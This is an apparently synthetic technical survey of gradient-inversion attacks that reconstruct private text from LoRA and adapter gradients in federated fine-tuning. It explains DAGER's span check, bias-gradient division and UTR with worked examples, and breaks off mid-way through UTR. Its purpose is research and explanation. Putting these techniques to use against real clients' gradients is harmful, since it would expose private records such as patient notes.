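# Reconstructing Private Text from Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning: Attacks on Adapters, Gradients and Tuned Models

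## What parameter-efficient fine-tuning shares, and with whom

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) is a family of methods for adapting a pretrained language model to a new task or a new body of text. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight in the model, of which there may be billions. PEFT trains a small set of weights, usually new ones, and leaves the rest frozen. The small set takes up little storage and is quick to send, which suits organisations that want to train a model together but cannot pool their text, such as banks or hospitals with patient notes. They exchange these weights without sharing the text itself. The privacy question is whether someone who receives the weights, or observes how they change during training, can reconstruct the text.

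A tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of these experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a vector of d numbers stored as one row of a table. The model takes the row for each token, adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, and passes the sums through a stack of Transformer blocks, which multiply them by further weight matrices. It then outputs a prediction, such as the next token or the label "positive review".

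Training compares the model's prediction with the right answer and measures the error as a single number, the loss. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each trainable weight, that show how much the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The trainer moves each weight a small step against its slope, then repeats the process with another batch of examples. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model that has already had its general training, usually with much less text. Changing a word in the batch generally changes the gradient, and every attack on gradients relies on this dependence.

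### LoRA and bottleneck adapters

The best-known PEFT method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take a frozen weight matrix W0 with d rows and d columns, which turns an input row vector x into xW0. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W0 + AB

The input-side matrix A has d rows and r columns, and the output-side matrix B has r rows and d columns. The inner width r is called the rank. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gives its typical range as 1 to 64. The layer's output is now xW0 + xAB. In the second term, A reduces the input from d numbers to r, and B expands the result back to d. B normally starts at zero, so the tuned model starts out identical to the base model.

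Suppose d = 4,096 and r = 16. A and B have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 weights each, so the pair has 131,072. The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million weights, 128 times as many. A tuned model contains many such pairs, typically in the attention layers of every block.

A bottleneck adapter is a small network with a nonlinearity in its waist. In the row-vector notation used for LoRA above, the formula that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *FedPETuning*, give for it is

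h ← f(h W_down) W_up

where h is a hidden vector, W_down narrows it from d numbers to r, f is the nonlinear function and W_up restores the width. Most implementations also include bias vectors and add the result back onto h. LoRA has no nonlinearity between its two matrices, and this turns out to matter a good deal to an attacker.

Adapters also tend to be bigger. Practitioners set their width through a reduction factor, the ratio of d to the bottleneck. At d = 4,096, a reduction factor of 16 gives a bottleneck of 256 and about 2.1 million weights, sixteen times as many as the LoRA pair above. Adapters vary in position too. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, distinguish layer adapters, which sit inside the Transformer blocks, from embedding adapters, which sit directly after the embedding table and so receive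 the private text in barely altered form.

### Who receives what

In federated fine-tuning, clients keep their text and send a server only gradients or changed weights. In each round of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the server sends the current PEFT weights to randomly chosen clients. Each client combines these with its own copy of the frozen base model, trains them on its local text and sends the changed weights back. The server then averages the returned weights, counting clients with more data more heavily. With RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, LoRA cut traffic to 1/141 of what full fine-tuning needs and lowered the average task score by about two points. Adapters cut traffic to 1/60 and lowered the score by less than one point. These savings would make PEFT attractive even if it had no privacy benefit.

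Clients may send a gradient, computed from one batch at one step, or an update, the total change in the weights after one or more local steps. A server that receives new weights gets the update by subtracting the old ones. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, point out that attack papers often assume a single gradient, while real systems typically run several local steps before sending anything, which makes inversion significantly harder. Their experiments used images.

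Parties other than the server can also see some of what fine-tuning shares. This literature considers five kinds of adversary, which have access to quite different information.

| Adversary | What it holds | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Passive server | The base model; the shared adapter after every round; each client's gradient or update, or only their sum under secure aggregation | Nothing |
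| Malicious server | Everything a passive server holds | The base model before training; the adapter in every round |
| Fellow client | The base model; the averaged adapter after each round; its own text and updates | Its own updates |
| Holder of a released adapter | The finished adapter weights and the base model they fit | Nothing during training, but it can run and inspect the tuned model at will |
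| User with prompts only | The tuned model's answers, sometimes with token probabilities | The prompt |

A passive server, also called honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but tries to infer the clients' data. Chen and colleagues assume that it knows the full base model and sees the victim's gradients in every round, but has no accomplices among the clients and no prior knowledge of their text. A rogue employee at the company running the server, or a hacker who broke into it, would have access to much the same information.

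Secure aggregation is a cryptographic technique that lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates, not their individual gradients. How much this protects clients depends on how well the attack handles large batches. In *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, Gupta, Gao and colleagues (2022) note that N clients with b similar samples each amount to one client with a batch of N × b.

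A malicious server tampers with what it sends. In the threat model of Sami and colleagues, it can poison the base model once, before fine-tuning, and alter the adapter in each round after that. Guo and colleagues call such attacks impractical because clients can check for manipulated architectures and weights. Sami and colleagues answer that people often download pretrained models without formal verification, and that training tends to run in the background at night, when nobody is watching the loss. Their answer seems plausible for phones, but less so for a hospital with a security team.

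How much a client can learn about another client's update depends on how many take part. With two clients and a known averaging rule, each can subtract its own contribution from the new adapter and obtain the other's update exactly. With a hundred, the same subtraction leaves a mixture of the other ninety-nine updates. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) points out that in systems without a server, where neighbours swap gradients directly, any participant can attack its neighbours.

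The last two adversaries gain access after training ends and never receive a gradient. The survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (Miranda, Ruzzetti et al., 2024) calls their two kinds of access white-box, where the user can download and inspect the weights, and black-box, where the user can only send inputs and read outputs.

The attacks an adversary can attempt vary with its access. Reconstruction means recovering the training text from gradients, updates or weights, and is usually called gradient inversion when it uses gradients or updates. The attacker needs no prior guess about the text and can attempt reconstruction on every batch.

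Data extraction means getting a trained model to output text from its training set. Miranda and colleagues call a text extractable if it is the model's most probable continuation of some prompt. Extraction can recover only text the model has memorised, which Gupta and colleagues describe as a small subset of the training text.

Membership inference is the narrowest of these attacks. The adversary already has a text and wants to know whether it was in the training set. A positive answer can still do harm, for example by revealing that someone was a patient at a clinic if the training set contains only that clinic's patients.

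An attack of one kind can use techniques from another. In an extraction attack on GPT-2 that Miranda and colleagues recount, the attackers generated a large number of texts and kept those to which GPT-2 gave a much higher probability than another model did. This comparison is a membership test. Results transfer less easily between attacks, since a model that never repeats its training text when prompted may still have produced gradients that revealed the text.

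### Early attacks and how to score them

The four attacks that later papers use as baselines all worked on full gradients from models without PEFT. The first, DLG (Zhu and colleagues, 2019), starts from a random dummy input and label, computes their gradient, and adjusts the input and label to reduce the squared distance to the real gradient, ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖². On the language model BERT, it recovered sentences from a conference web page almost word for word. *TAG* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) added absolute differences to the distance, with more weight on the layers near the input, and recovered up to 88.9% of the tokens in CoLA, a collection of short sentences from linguistics publications. *LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) alternated gradient matching with random rearrangements of the words, keeping a rearrangement if it improved a combined score of gradient distance and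 probability under GPT-2. FILM (Gupta and colleagues, 2022) no longer relied mainly on gradient matching. In the gradient of the embedding table, only the rows for words in the batch are non-zero, so the attacker can read off the batch's vocabulary. A language model then assembles sentences from those words by beam search, which extends the few most probable partial sentences one word at a time. *FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) lists the largest batches these attacks handled as one text for DLG and TAG, four for LAMP and 128 for FILM.

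In LAMP, Balunović and colleagues found that an update from four local steps on one sentence each leaked about as much as a single gradient over four sentences. They used a learning rate of 0.00005, so the weights hardly moved between steps. Zhang and colleagues tried learning rates up to 200 times higher in their federated tests, and it is unclear whether updates and gradients would still leak about equally at those rates.

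Most of these papers measure the quality of a reconstruction with ROUGE, a family of scores first developed to evaluate automatic summaries. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap of single words between the recovered and the true text, and ROUGE-2 measures the overlap of pairs of adjacent words. Both usually combine precision (the share of the recovered text that is correct) and recall (the share of the true text that the attack recovered). Scores range from 0 to 100, with 100 for a perfect copy.

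Suppose the private sentence is "The cat chases the mouse" and the attack returns "The mouse chases the cat". The meaning is reversed, but ROUGE-1 is still 100 because every word was recovered, ignoring capitals. ROUGE-2 is 75 because the recovered sentence contains three of the original's four word pairs: "the cat", "chases the" and "the mouse", but not "cat chases".

Longer sentences can come out much more scrambled. When Balunović and colleagues ran TAG on the CoLA sentences with BERT-large, it scored 82.9 on ROUGE-1 and 14.6 on ROUGE-2. A high ROUGE-1 with a low ROUGE-2 indicates that the attack recovered the words but not their order. One of TAG's outputs, from the smaller BERT-base, reads "man seem taller than mary kissed has john mph never"; the original was about Mary never having kissed a man taller than John. Gradient matching can bring the recovered embeddings close to the true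 ones and still leave them in the wrong positions, because the position vectors may have little influence on the gradient. "Weather is nice" and "nice weather is" can fit the observed gradient about equally well.

Attacks that rely on a language model can fail in the opposite way, by returning fluent text with wrong facts, which is harder to spot. One sentence in FILM's tests concerned a man who died in a plane crash on 29 March 1959 on the way to Bangui. The recovered version has the plane crash and the phrase "while en route to", but the destination is Guadalcanal and the date is in April 2015. Gupta and colleagues therefore also measure the share of names, dates, addresses and similar details recovered exactly. This is probably a better measure of harm to a real person than ROUGE, though papers report it less often.

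### Whether fewer numbers mean less leakage

Zhu and colleagues write that before DLG, people generally believed gradients were safe to share. PEFT led to a narrower version of this belief, that full gradients may leak but a client that sends less than 1% of the weights reveals correspondingly little. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues argued that reconstruction from so few parameters is "intractable for the attacker", based on a test in which PEFT cut the precision of DLG's recovered words by an average of 40.7%. Meerza and colleagues still write that PEFT "narrows the attack surface", although their paper aims to attack it. Chen and colleagues call the safety of lightweight adaptation a "prevailing belief" and set out to refute it.

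A better argument for the belief than the size of the update is that LoRA normally freezes the embedding table. FILM depends on that table's gradient, and Gupta and colleagues themselves proposed freezing the table as a defence. With the table frozen, the server never receives the list of words that the gradient would reveal. Anyone who tested a LoRA system against the attacks of 2019 to 2022 would have had grounds for optimism. But a failed attack doesn't show how much can leak, because a different method may succeed on the same update.

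A LoRA update can be 128 times smaller than the full update and still have far more room than a private sentence needs. If every token were equally likely at every position, identifying a 32-token sentence from a vocabulary of 50,257 would take 32 × log₂(50,257), or about 500 bits. Real sentences are far more predictable, so they need fewer. The LoRA pair with d = 4,096 and r = 16 has 131,072 weights. At 16 bits per weight, that is about 2.1 million bits, enough for some 4,200 such sentences. A batch of 128 sentences, the largest that FILM handled, would fill about 3% of one pair, and a model has many pairs.

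The parameter count does begin to limit reconstruction when the training set is very large. A released adapter trained on millions of documents cannot hold them all verbatim, whatever the attacker does. A single gradient from a modest batch is far from this limit.

Having enough capacity to hold a sentence does not prove that the sentence is there, or that anyone could read it. At LoRA's first step, B is zero, so the gradient for A is exactly zero whatever the text, and half of the 131,072 numbers contain no information about it. Later gradients do contain information, but they are sums over all the tokens in the batch, and different texts can give sums that are hard to tell apart.

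For a linear layer whose inputs are the rows of X, the gradient of the weights is XᵀG, where G holds the error signals passed back from the loss. Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the layer's input vectors. The same is true of the gradient for A in a LoRA pair once B is no longer zero, and DAGER, a 2024 attack, exploits this. Whether an attacker can recover the input vectors from these sums depends on how many vectors went into them and how many columns are available. Sami and colleagues stress that each LoRA matrix yields only r columns.

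## How a LoRA gradient reveals which tokens were used

Each column of a linear layer's gradient mixes every token in the batch. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) tests which tokens could have gone into that mixture instead of trying to separate them. A text can contain only tokens from the model's vocabulary, and the server knows each token's embedding, so it can test them one by one. The paper developed this test, called the span check, for a passive server that receives full gradients, and then applied it to LoRA.

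### The subspace behind the gradient

Suppose a batch contains n tokens, counted over all its texts. Their input vectors x₁, …, xₙ form the rows of X, and the layer computes Y = XW. The output for token i in column j is

Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ Xᵢₖ Wₖⱼ

A small increase in the weight Wₖⱼ changes Yᵢⱼ by Xᵢₖ times as much, and it affects no other column of Y. Adding up the effects on the loss over all n tokens gives

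∂L/∂Wₖⱼ = Σᵢ Xᵢₖ (∂L/∂Yᵢⱼ)

or, for the whole matrix at once, ∂L/∂W = Xᵀ(∂L/∂Y). If G stands for ∂L/∂Y, then column j of the gradient is G₁ⱼx₁ + … + Gₙⱼxₙ.

The server does not know the coefficients in G, but it doesn't need them, because every weighted sum of x₁, …, xₙ lies in the subspace that these vectors span. For a 20-token sentence in a model with d = 4,096, that subspace has at most 20 dimensions. Petrov and colleagues prove that a random vector almost surely lies outside it. Embeddings are not random, so only experiments can show whether the embeddings of wrong tokens lie outside it in practice.

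In a LoRA layer the output is Y = XW0 + XAB, and the client shares gradients for A and B only. Let H = XA, the r numbers to which A reduces each token. A is then a linear layer with input X and output H, so the same rule gives ∂L/∂A = Xᵀ(∂L/∂H). Because H reaches the output through B, ∂L/∂H = GBᵀ, and therefore

∂L/∂A = XᵀGBᵀ

This matrix has d rows and r columns. LoRA reduces the number of columns from d to r, but each column is still a weighted sum of the full d-dimensional input vectors.

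### A four-word vocabulary

A toy model with d = 4 and r = 2 shows how the test works. Its vocabulary has four words, with the embeddings fever = (1, 0, 1, 0), cough = (0, 1, 0, 1), rash = (1, 1, 0, 0) and pain = (0, 1, 1, 0). Positions play no role. The private text is "fever cough", and the error signals that arrive at A's output are (2, 1) for "fever" and (1, −1) for "cough". The gradient of A then has two columns:

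2 × fever + 1 × cough = (2, 1, 2, 1)

1 × fever − 1 × cough = (1, −1, 1, −1)

In both columns, the first number equals the third and the second equals the fourth. The combinations of the two columns are exactly the vectors with this property, so the server only has to check each word's vector for it. "Fever" and "cough" pass. "Rash" fails because its first number is 1 and its third is 0, and "pain" fails for a similar reason.

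Now let the text be "fever cough rash", with an error signal of (1, 1) for "rash" and the same signals as before for the other two words. The columns become (3, 2, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 1, −1). These two columns span only a plane within the three-dimensional space spanned by the three true words, and none of those words happens to lie on that plane. The table gives each word's distance from the plane in the two cases.

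| Word | Distance when the text is "fever cough" | Distance when the text is "fever cough rash" |
|---|---|---|
| fever | 0 | 0.52 |
| cough | 0 | 0.26 |
| rash | 1 | 0.78 |
| pain | 1 | 1.01 |

A test that accepts only distances near zero finds both words of the shorter text and none of the longer one. The three true words still lie closer to the plane than "pain" does, so some information survives. That ranking would be enough to identify the text with four candidates, but with 50,000, many wrong tokens could lie just as close.

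Full fine-tuning of the same layer would give the server four columns, which would normally span the whole three-dimensional space of "fever", "cough" and "rash". All three words would then pass, and "pain" would still fail.

### From tokens to sentences

DAGER first applies the span check at the first attention layer, where a token's input vector depends only on the token and, in some models, its position. The server computes perpendicular unit vectors that span the gradient's columns and drops those weak enough to have come from rounding errors. It then computes the input vector of every token in the vocabulary at every position and measures its distance from the span of the remaining vectors. Petrov and colleagues accept a token if this distance is below 0.00001.

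In GPT-2, which adds position vectors before the first layer, the first-layer check gives a separate list of candidate tokens for each position. Llama models apply position information only after the projection, so the check returns one unordered set of tokens for the whole batch. The check can also accept wrong tokens. On GPT-2, with 32 texts totaling 391 tokens, it narrowed the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, when there were 32 to find.

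The second attention layer removes the wrong tokens and supplies the order. Its input vectors have already passed through one Transformer block, so each depends on the surrounding text. In a decoder, the type of model that writes text from left to right, the vector at a given position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The server can therefore build sentences one token at a time:

1. Treat each candidate opening token as a one-token text, run it through the first block, and check the result against the gradient of the second layer. Keep the tokens that pass.
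2. Extend each surviving text by every candidate for the next position, run the extended texts through the first block, and check the new vectors.
3. Repeat until no text can grow further.

In the toy example, the server would try both "fever" and "cough" as openings. The second-layer check rejects "cough" as an opening because it follows "fever" in the private text, where the first block gives it a different vector than it would have at the start. "Fever" passes the check, and "fever cough" passes next. In the GPT-2 batch of 32 texts, this check left exactly the 32 true opening tokens.

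The procedure needs only the first block of the model and does not use a language model to judge whether a sentence sounds plausible. An unusual surname or a case number should therefore be as easy to recover as a common word, whereas FILM was weak at recovering such text. The server also does not need to know the labels or lengths of the texts.

DAGER's results on full gradients were close to perfect. With GPT-2 and eight film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset, it scored 100 on ROUGE-1, compared with 6.8 for LAMP. With Llama-2 7B and a batch of 128 reviews, it scored 99.7, although 100 such batches took 523 hours.

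Encoders such as BERT, which read the whole text at once, are harder to attack. Every second-layer vector depends on every token in the sentence, so the server has to test complete sentences, and their number grows exponentially with length. DAGER limits the search to the most likely tokens at each position and to 10 million combinations. For BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, ROUGE-1 fell from 100 with one review to 37.1 with eight. ROUGE-2 with eight reviews was 11.4.

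### When the check works

Under LoRA, the span check on A requires that the batch has at most r tokens and that the matrix of error signals, GBᵀ, has full rank n, meaning no token's error signal is a linear combination of the others. Petrov and colleagues require fewer than r tokens, but Sami and colleagues restate the condition to allow exactly r. The toy example, with two tokens and a rank of two, shows why the check still works with exactly r tokens.

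If the error signals for "fever" and "cough" had been (2, 1) and (4, 2), the two columns would have been (2, 4, 2, 4) and (1, 2, 1, 2), which lie on a single line that contains neither word. Petrov and colleagues argue that such coincidences are rare as long as the loss depends on every token. When a model trains to predict the next token, the last token of each text is always an exception. It serves only as a target, so it never enters the gradient as an input and DAGER can't recover it.

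Too many tokens cause opposite failures in full fine-tuning and LoRA. With full fine-tuning, once the batch has d tokens or more, the columns can span the entire space and every token in the vocabulary passes. For GPT-2, where d = 768, ROUGE-1 on Rotten Tomatoes fell from 98.0 with 32 reviews to 2.8 with 64. With LoRA and more than r tokens, the columns cover too little of the inputs' subspace, and even the true tokens fail. Meerza and colleagues say this low rank creates a large null space, which lets many plausible sequences produce similar gradients.

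For this attack, LoRA lowers the limit from just under d tokens to r. At d = 4,096 and r = 16, the limit is about 256 times lower, which is real protection against a span check on one matrix. But the limit applies to each matrix separately. The query and value projections in one attention layer receive the same inputs, so if both have LoRA pairs, a server can put their gradients for A side by side and work with 2r columns.

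If a client takes several local steps before sending an update, the tokens from all of those steps count toward the limit. The embedding table is frozen, so the input vectors at the first layer stay the same throughout training. If the client uses plain gradient descent, the total change in A is still a set of weighted sums of those vectors, now covering every local batch. For a client that trains on 50 sentences before sending an update, the check would need a rank in the hundreds to work.

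The inputs to the second layer change as the weights below them are updated. In a test with full fine-tuning of GPT-2, DAGER still scored a ROUGE-1 of 95.4 after ten passes over 16 reviews at a learning rate of 0.0001, and 84.2 at 0.0005. Those tests also assume plain gradient descent. Adam, a very common optimiser, rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, and the rescaled columns are in general no longer weighted sums of the inputs. A server that receives only Adam's updates could not apply the span check to them directly.

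### The first step, when B is zero

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start A at random values and B at zero. Putting B = 0 into the formula for A's gradient gives

∂L/∂A = XᵀG0 = 0

whatever X and G are. The intuition is that A's output has to pass through B to reach the loss. While B is zero, a small change in A has no effect on the model's prediction, so every slope for A is exactly zero.

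The client also sends the gradient of B, and this one is not zero. B is a linear layer whose input is H = XA, so

∂L/∂B = HᵀG = AᵀXᵀG

Each column is a weighted sum of the tokens' reduced vectors, which have r numbers each. The server sent out A, so it can use A to reduce every embedding in the vocabulary and check which of the reduced vectors lie in the span of the columns.

The check on B's gradient is weaker because the subspace lies in r dimensions instead of d. With r tokens in the batch, their reduced vectors normally fill the whole space and every candidate passes, so the check works only if the text has fewer than r tokens. In the toy model, r = 2, so the text can contain only one word. Suppose A turns "fever" into (2, 1) and "cough" into (0, 3). If the text is "fever" alone, every column of B's gradient is a multiple of (2, 1), and "cough" fails. If the text is "fever cough", the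 two reduced vectors span the plane, so "rash" and "pain" pass as well. Even below the limit, wrong tokens have fewer directions in which to lie outside the subspace, so rounding errors should do more damage than in A's gradient.

*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), which studies attacks by a dishonest server on question-answering systems, treats the two gradients as partial views of the full gradient XᵀG, one multiplied on the right by Bᵀ and the other on the left by Aᵀ. A server can combine them into an estimate of XᵀG. This estimate often has an effective rank below r because a few directions account for most of its magnitude, so a server may be able to separate somewhat fewer tokens than the nominal rank suggests.

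A's first gradient is zero, but a passive server can simply wait for later ones, because B is no longer zero after one step. B's rank is then at most the number of tokens that contributed to that step, which can limit the rank of A's next gradient. Petrov and colleagues accordingly describe the effect as lasting for the first few steps. In federated training, B combines updates from many clients, so its rank could reach r after a single round.

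A's gradient may remain small for much longer than that. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) reports that A stays nearly frozen throughout fine-tuning when B starts at zero. In exact arithmetic, the gradient's size would not matter to an attacker, since the span check depends only on the directions of the columns. But the same amount of added noise obscures a small gradient more than a large one.

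Other LoRA setups change what the server receives. Some implementations reverse the usual initialization, setting A to zero and B to random values; *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) discusses both options. B's first gradient is then zero, and A's first gradient already contains weighted sums of the complete input vectors, so the server doesn't have to wait for them. LoRA-FA, a variant that *LoRA-DA* (2025) describes, freezes A throughout training to save memory. A client that uses it never computes a gradient for A, so the server has only the reduced vectors in B's gradient to work with.

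### DAGER's test on LoRA

Petrov and colleagues showed DAGER working on LoRA in a 2024 experiment, which they describe in one paragraph of their paper's appendix. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on Rotten Tomatoes with a batch size of 4 and a rank of 256, training for three epochs (passes through the data) before attacking so that B would be well away from zero. They then ran the span checks on the gradients of A instead of W. DAGER scored 94.8 on ROUGE-1 and 94.2 on ROUGE-2, so it recovered nearly all the words and their order.

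Each attacked batch seems more likely to have contained four reviews than 16, the default batch size in the results table. The reviews typically run from 10 to 27 words, so four fit easily within the 256-token limit, while 16 would total 160 to 432 words and often exceed it.

Petrov and colleagues, citing an earlier study of LoRA, call a rank of 256 standard for Llama-2, but most of this literature uses much lower ranks. Sami and colleagues' typical range stops at 64, and *Decentralized Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual choices as 2, 4, 8 and 16. At a rank of 64, a batch could contain six of the shortest Rotten Tomatoes reviews or two of the longest. At a rank of 8, even the shortest review, at ten words, would be too long. When Sami and colleagues ran DAGER on 16-token texts, its reconstructions became much worse once the rank fell below 16.

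The test is therefore good evidence that LoRA's structure does not prevent exact recovery, and it refutes the general claim that having so few parameters makes reconstruction intractable. It is much weaker evidence that exact recovery would work in a typical deployment with a rank of 8 or 16 and several sentences in a batch.

### Larger batches and cheaper searches

Two attacks from 2026 use the same subspace and target cases where DAGER struggles. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) addresses large batches of long texts, in which DAGER tends to merge sentences with similar openings or repeat plausible words. It first splits the first layer's query gradient into slices, one for each attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer). It then scores every token by how well it fits the slices, how consistently it fits them across heads, and a measure from the gradient of the feed-forward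 layer, the other main part of a Transformer block. A beam search assembles candidate sentences from the best-scoring tokens, guided by the second layer's gradient and each sentence's fluency.

SOMP's last stage, its most distinctive, relies on the fact that the gradient of a batch is the average of the gradients its sentences would produce separately. SOMP computes the gradient of each candidate sentence, picks the sentence whose gradient best matches the observed one, subtracts its contribution, and looks for the next sentence in what remains. Removing this stage hurt the results more than removing any other part. On IMDB film reviews with GPT-J-6B, a 2021 model with six billion parameters, SOMP scored 73.5 with eight reviews in the batch and 76.4 with sixteen, against 39.2 and 31.6 for DAGER. One table labels these scores ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts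 share in the same order, gaps allowed; another gives the same figures for eight reviews as ROUGE-2. The gap between the attacks is large whichever label is correct. Li and Li also report that SOMP recovers some meaningful text from batches of 128.

SOMP is faster than DAGER only on hard cases. With GPT-2 and sixteen IMDB reviews, SOMP took 672 seconds per batch with its narrowest search and 1,308 with its widest, while DAGER took 1,127. On single short sentences, DAGER was about twice as fast as SOMP.

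*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vocabulary search with gradual adjustment of a vector. It starts from a random vector, measures its distance to the gradient's subspace at each of the first 15 layers, and adjusts the vector step by step to reduce the total. It looks up the nearest real token only at the end. For decoders it does this one token at a time, as in DAGER. For encoders it adjusts all the vectors together and also requires them to jointly cover the whole subspace. Without this requirement, several recovered sentences tend to become copies of one another, and ROUGE-1 in the paper's test dropped from 72.2 to 41.4.

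TIGER's largest gain is on encoders that add position information after the projection, where DAGER's first stage yields only an unordered bag of tokens. For two texts of 16 tokens each, Kalikman and colleagues count about 1.3 × 10³⁵ ways to arrange the bag, far too many to test. On EmbeddingGemma-300M, a small encoder from Google, TIGER reached a ROUGE-1 of 87.8 for a batch of two such texts and 60.3 for a batch of 16. The attack requires a lot of optimisation, with 500 random starts of 3,000 steps each, repeated for every token when the model is a decoder. TIGER also assumes that the server knows the length of every text, whereas DAGER can work out the lengths.

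TIGER tolerates imprecise gradients better than DAGER because it never makes a yes-or-no decision about a token. Kalikman and colleagues rounded the gradients of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a decoder, to BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. DAGER's ROUGE-1 score fell to zero, while TIGER's fell from 99.1 to 94.5. Petrov and colleagues earlier reported scores above 99 for DAGER on Llama-3.1 8B at 16-bit precision, so the outcome probably depends on the exact format, or on whether the reduced precision applies to the model or to the gradients.

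Neither SOMP nor TIGER has a published test on gradients from LoRA or any other PEFT method, and neither is likely to work on them unchanged. SOMP's final stage should still work, because LoRA gradients from separate sentences also add up. Its token scores would probably need changes. Multiplying by Bᵀ mixes the heads, so the columns of A's gradient no longer correspond to individual heads, and a client that puts LoRA only in the attention layers never computes a feed-forward gradient. TIGER needs a subspace that contains the true input vectors. Kalikman and colleagues expect TIGER to fail with full gradients as the number of tokens approaches d. By the same reasoning, the limit with A's gradient alone would be r.

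## How bottleneck adapters expose their inputs through weight and bias gradients

LoRA's gradient for A consists of weighted sums of the input vectors, with weights the server doesn't know. A bottleneck adapter usually also has bias vectors, and the gradient of each bias entry equals the total of the weights in the corresponding sum. If only one input contributed to a sum, the server can divide the sum by this total to recover the input directly, without searching a vocabulary.

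### One neuron and one input

The adapter's first layer narrows an input x from d numbers to r. Each of the r outputs comes from one neuron, which has a column of weights w and a bias b:

z = x · w + b, output = max(z, 0)

ReLU, the function max(z, 0), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active for an input if z is positive.

Let δ be the slope of the loss with respect to z. A small increase in the k-th weight changes z by xₖ times as much, while a small increase in the bias changes z by exactly the same amount. Therefore

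∂L/∂w = δx and ∂L/∂b = δ

and dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x exactly. If the neuron is inactive, both gradients are zero and the division is impossible.

*Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (2021) credits this derivation to a 2017 paper by Phong and colleagues. The derivation holds whatever layers follow, and the server does not need the label. When several neurons are active, *Does the Readout Bypass Leak the Input?* (2026) suggests using the one with the largest bias gradient, because dividing by a tiny gradient magnifies rounding errors.

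The division needs a nonzero bias gradient, so it fails at the first step if W_up starts at zero, as LoRA's B does. It also needs a true gradient, and *Does the Readout Bypass Leak the Input?* points out that an update from several steps of Adam is not one. Adam's first step has nearly the same size for every weight, so dividing the changes after that step would give only the sign of each number in x. Several hundred signs might still be enough to identify a single token.

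### Several inputs

A sentence gives the adapter one input vector per token, and the gradients add up over all of them. Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting Through Privacy*, give the ratio for inputs x₁, …, xₙ as

α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ, where αᵢ = δᵢ / (δ₁ + … + δₙ)

The coefficients add up to 1, although some can be negative. Chen and colleagues write the ratio as a plain sum of the active inputs, which is wrong even when all the signals are equal. This error does not affect their attack, which uses only the subspace the ratios span.

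The four-word vocabulary from the LoRA example shows the mixing. Suppose an adapter has two neurons with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0, 0) and zero biases. The private text is again "fever cough", with fever = (1, 0, 1, 0) and cough = (0, 1, 0, 1). Both words activate the first neuron, with a signal of 2 for "fever" and 1 for "cough". Only "cough" activates the second, with a signal of 4.

| Neuron | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
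|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 × fever + 1 × cough = (2, 1, 2, 1) | 3 | (0.67, 0.33, 0.67, 0.33) |
| Second | 4 × cough = (0, 4, 0, 4) | 4 | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

The second neuron's ratio matches "cough". The first neuron's ratio matches no word, but 1.5 times the first ratio minus 0.5 times the second is (1, 0, 1, 0), which is "fever". No combination of the two ratios gives "rash" or "pain". This is the same span check as before, applied to an adapter.

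Dividing a column by a number only rescales it, so the ratios span the same subspace as the undivided weight gradients. A server therefore needs the bias gradient only to read off an isolated input. For a mixture, it could run the span check without the bias gradient.

Isolated inputs are rare in ordinary text. According to *SPEAR* (2024), about half of the values entering a ReLU layer are positive at initialisation. If each of 20 tokens had an independent 50% chance of activating a neuron, exactly one token would activate it in about 2 of every 100,000 cases. Even an adapter with 640 neurons would usually isolate no tokens. A malicious server can make isolation much more common by choosing the weights, as NeuroImprint does with a planted adapter.

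The ratio also recovers only the layer's direct input, a limit that *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) emphasises. Deep in a model, that input is a hidden vector that the attacker must still turn back into text. Directly after the embedding table, it is a token's embedding, sometimes with a position vector added, and the server can look up the matching token.

### The UTR attack

Chen and colleagues based their attack, unordered-word-bag-based text reconstruction (UTR), on this second case. A passive server runs the attack using the gradients of two adapters, one directly after the embeddings and one after the first Transformer block.

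UTR recovers the words from the embedding adapter. It computes the ratio for every neuron in the adapter's first layer, then checks every token in the vocabulary against the subspace that the ratios span. The result is a bag of words with no order or division into sentences. In one test with BERT, the private batch consisted of "The child was never deceived" and "Jason persuaded Medea that she should desert her family". The bag contained 20 tokens, including the fragments "med" and "##ea" and the markers for the start and end of a text.

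UTR then assembles sentences by beam search:

1. Extend each partial sentence by every token in the bag.
2. Discard sentences that repeat a word immediately, fail a grammar checker with more than 50 rules, or make too little sense. For the last test, UTR uses SBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, and requires a similarity above 0.2.
3. Run the remaining sentences through the first block and check whether the resulting vectors lie in the subspace from the second adapter's gradient. Keep the best matches and repeat.

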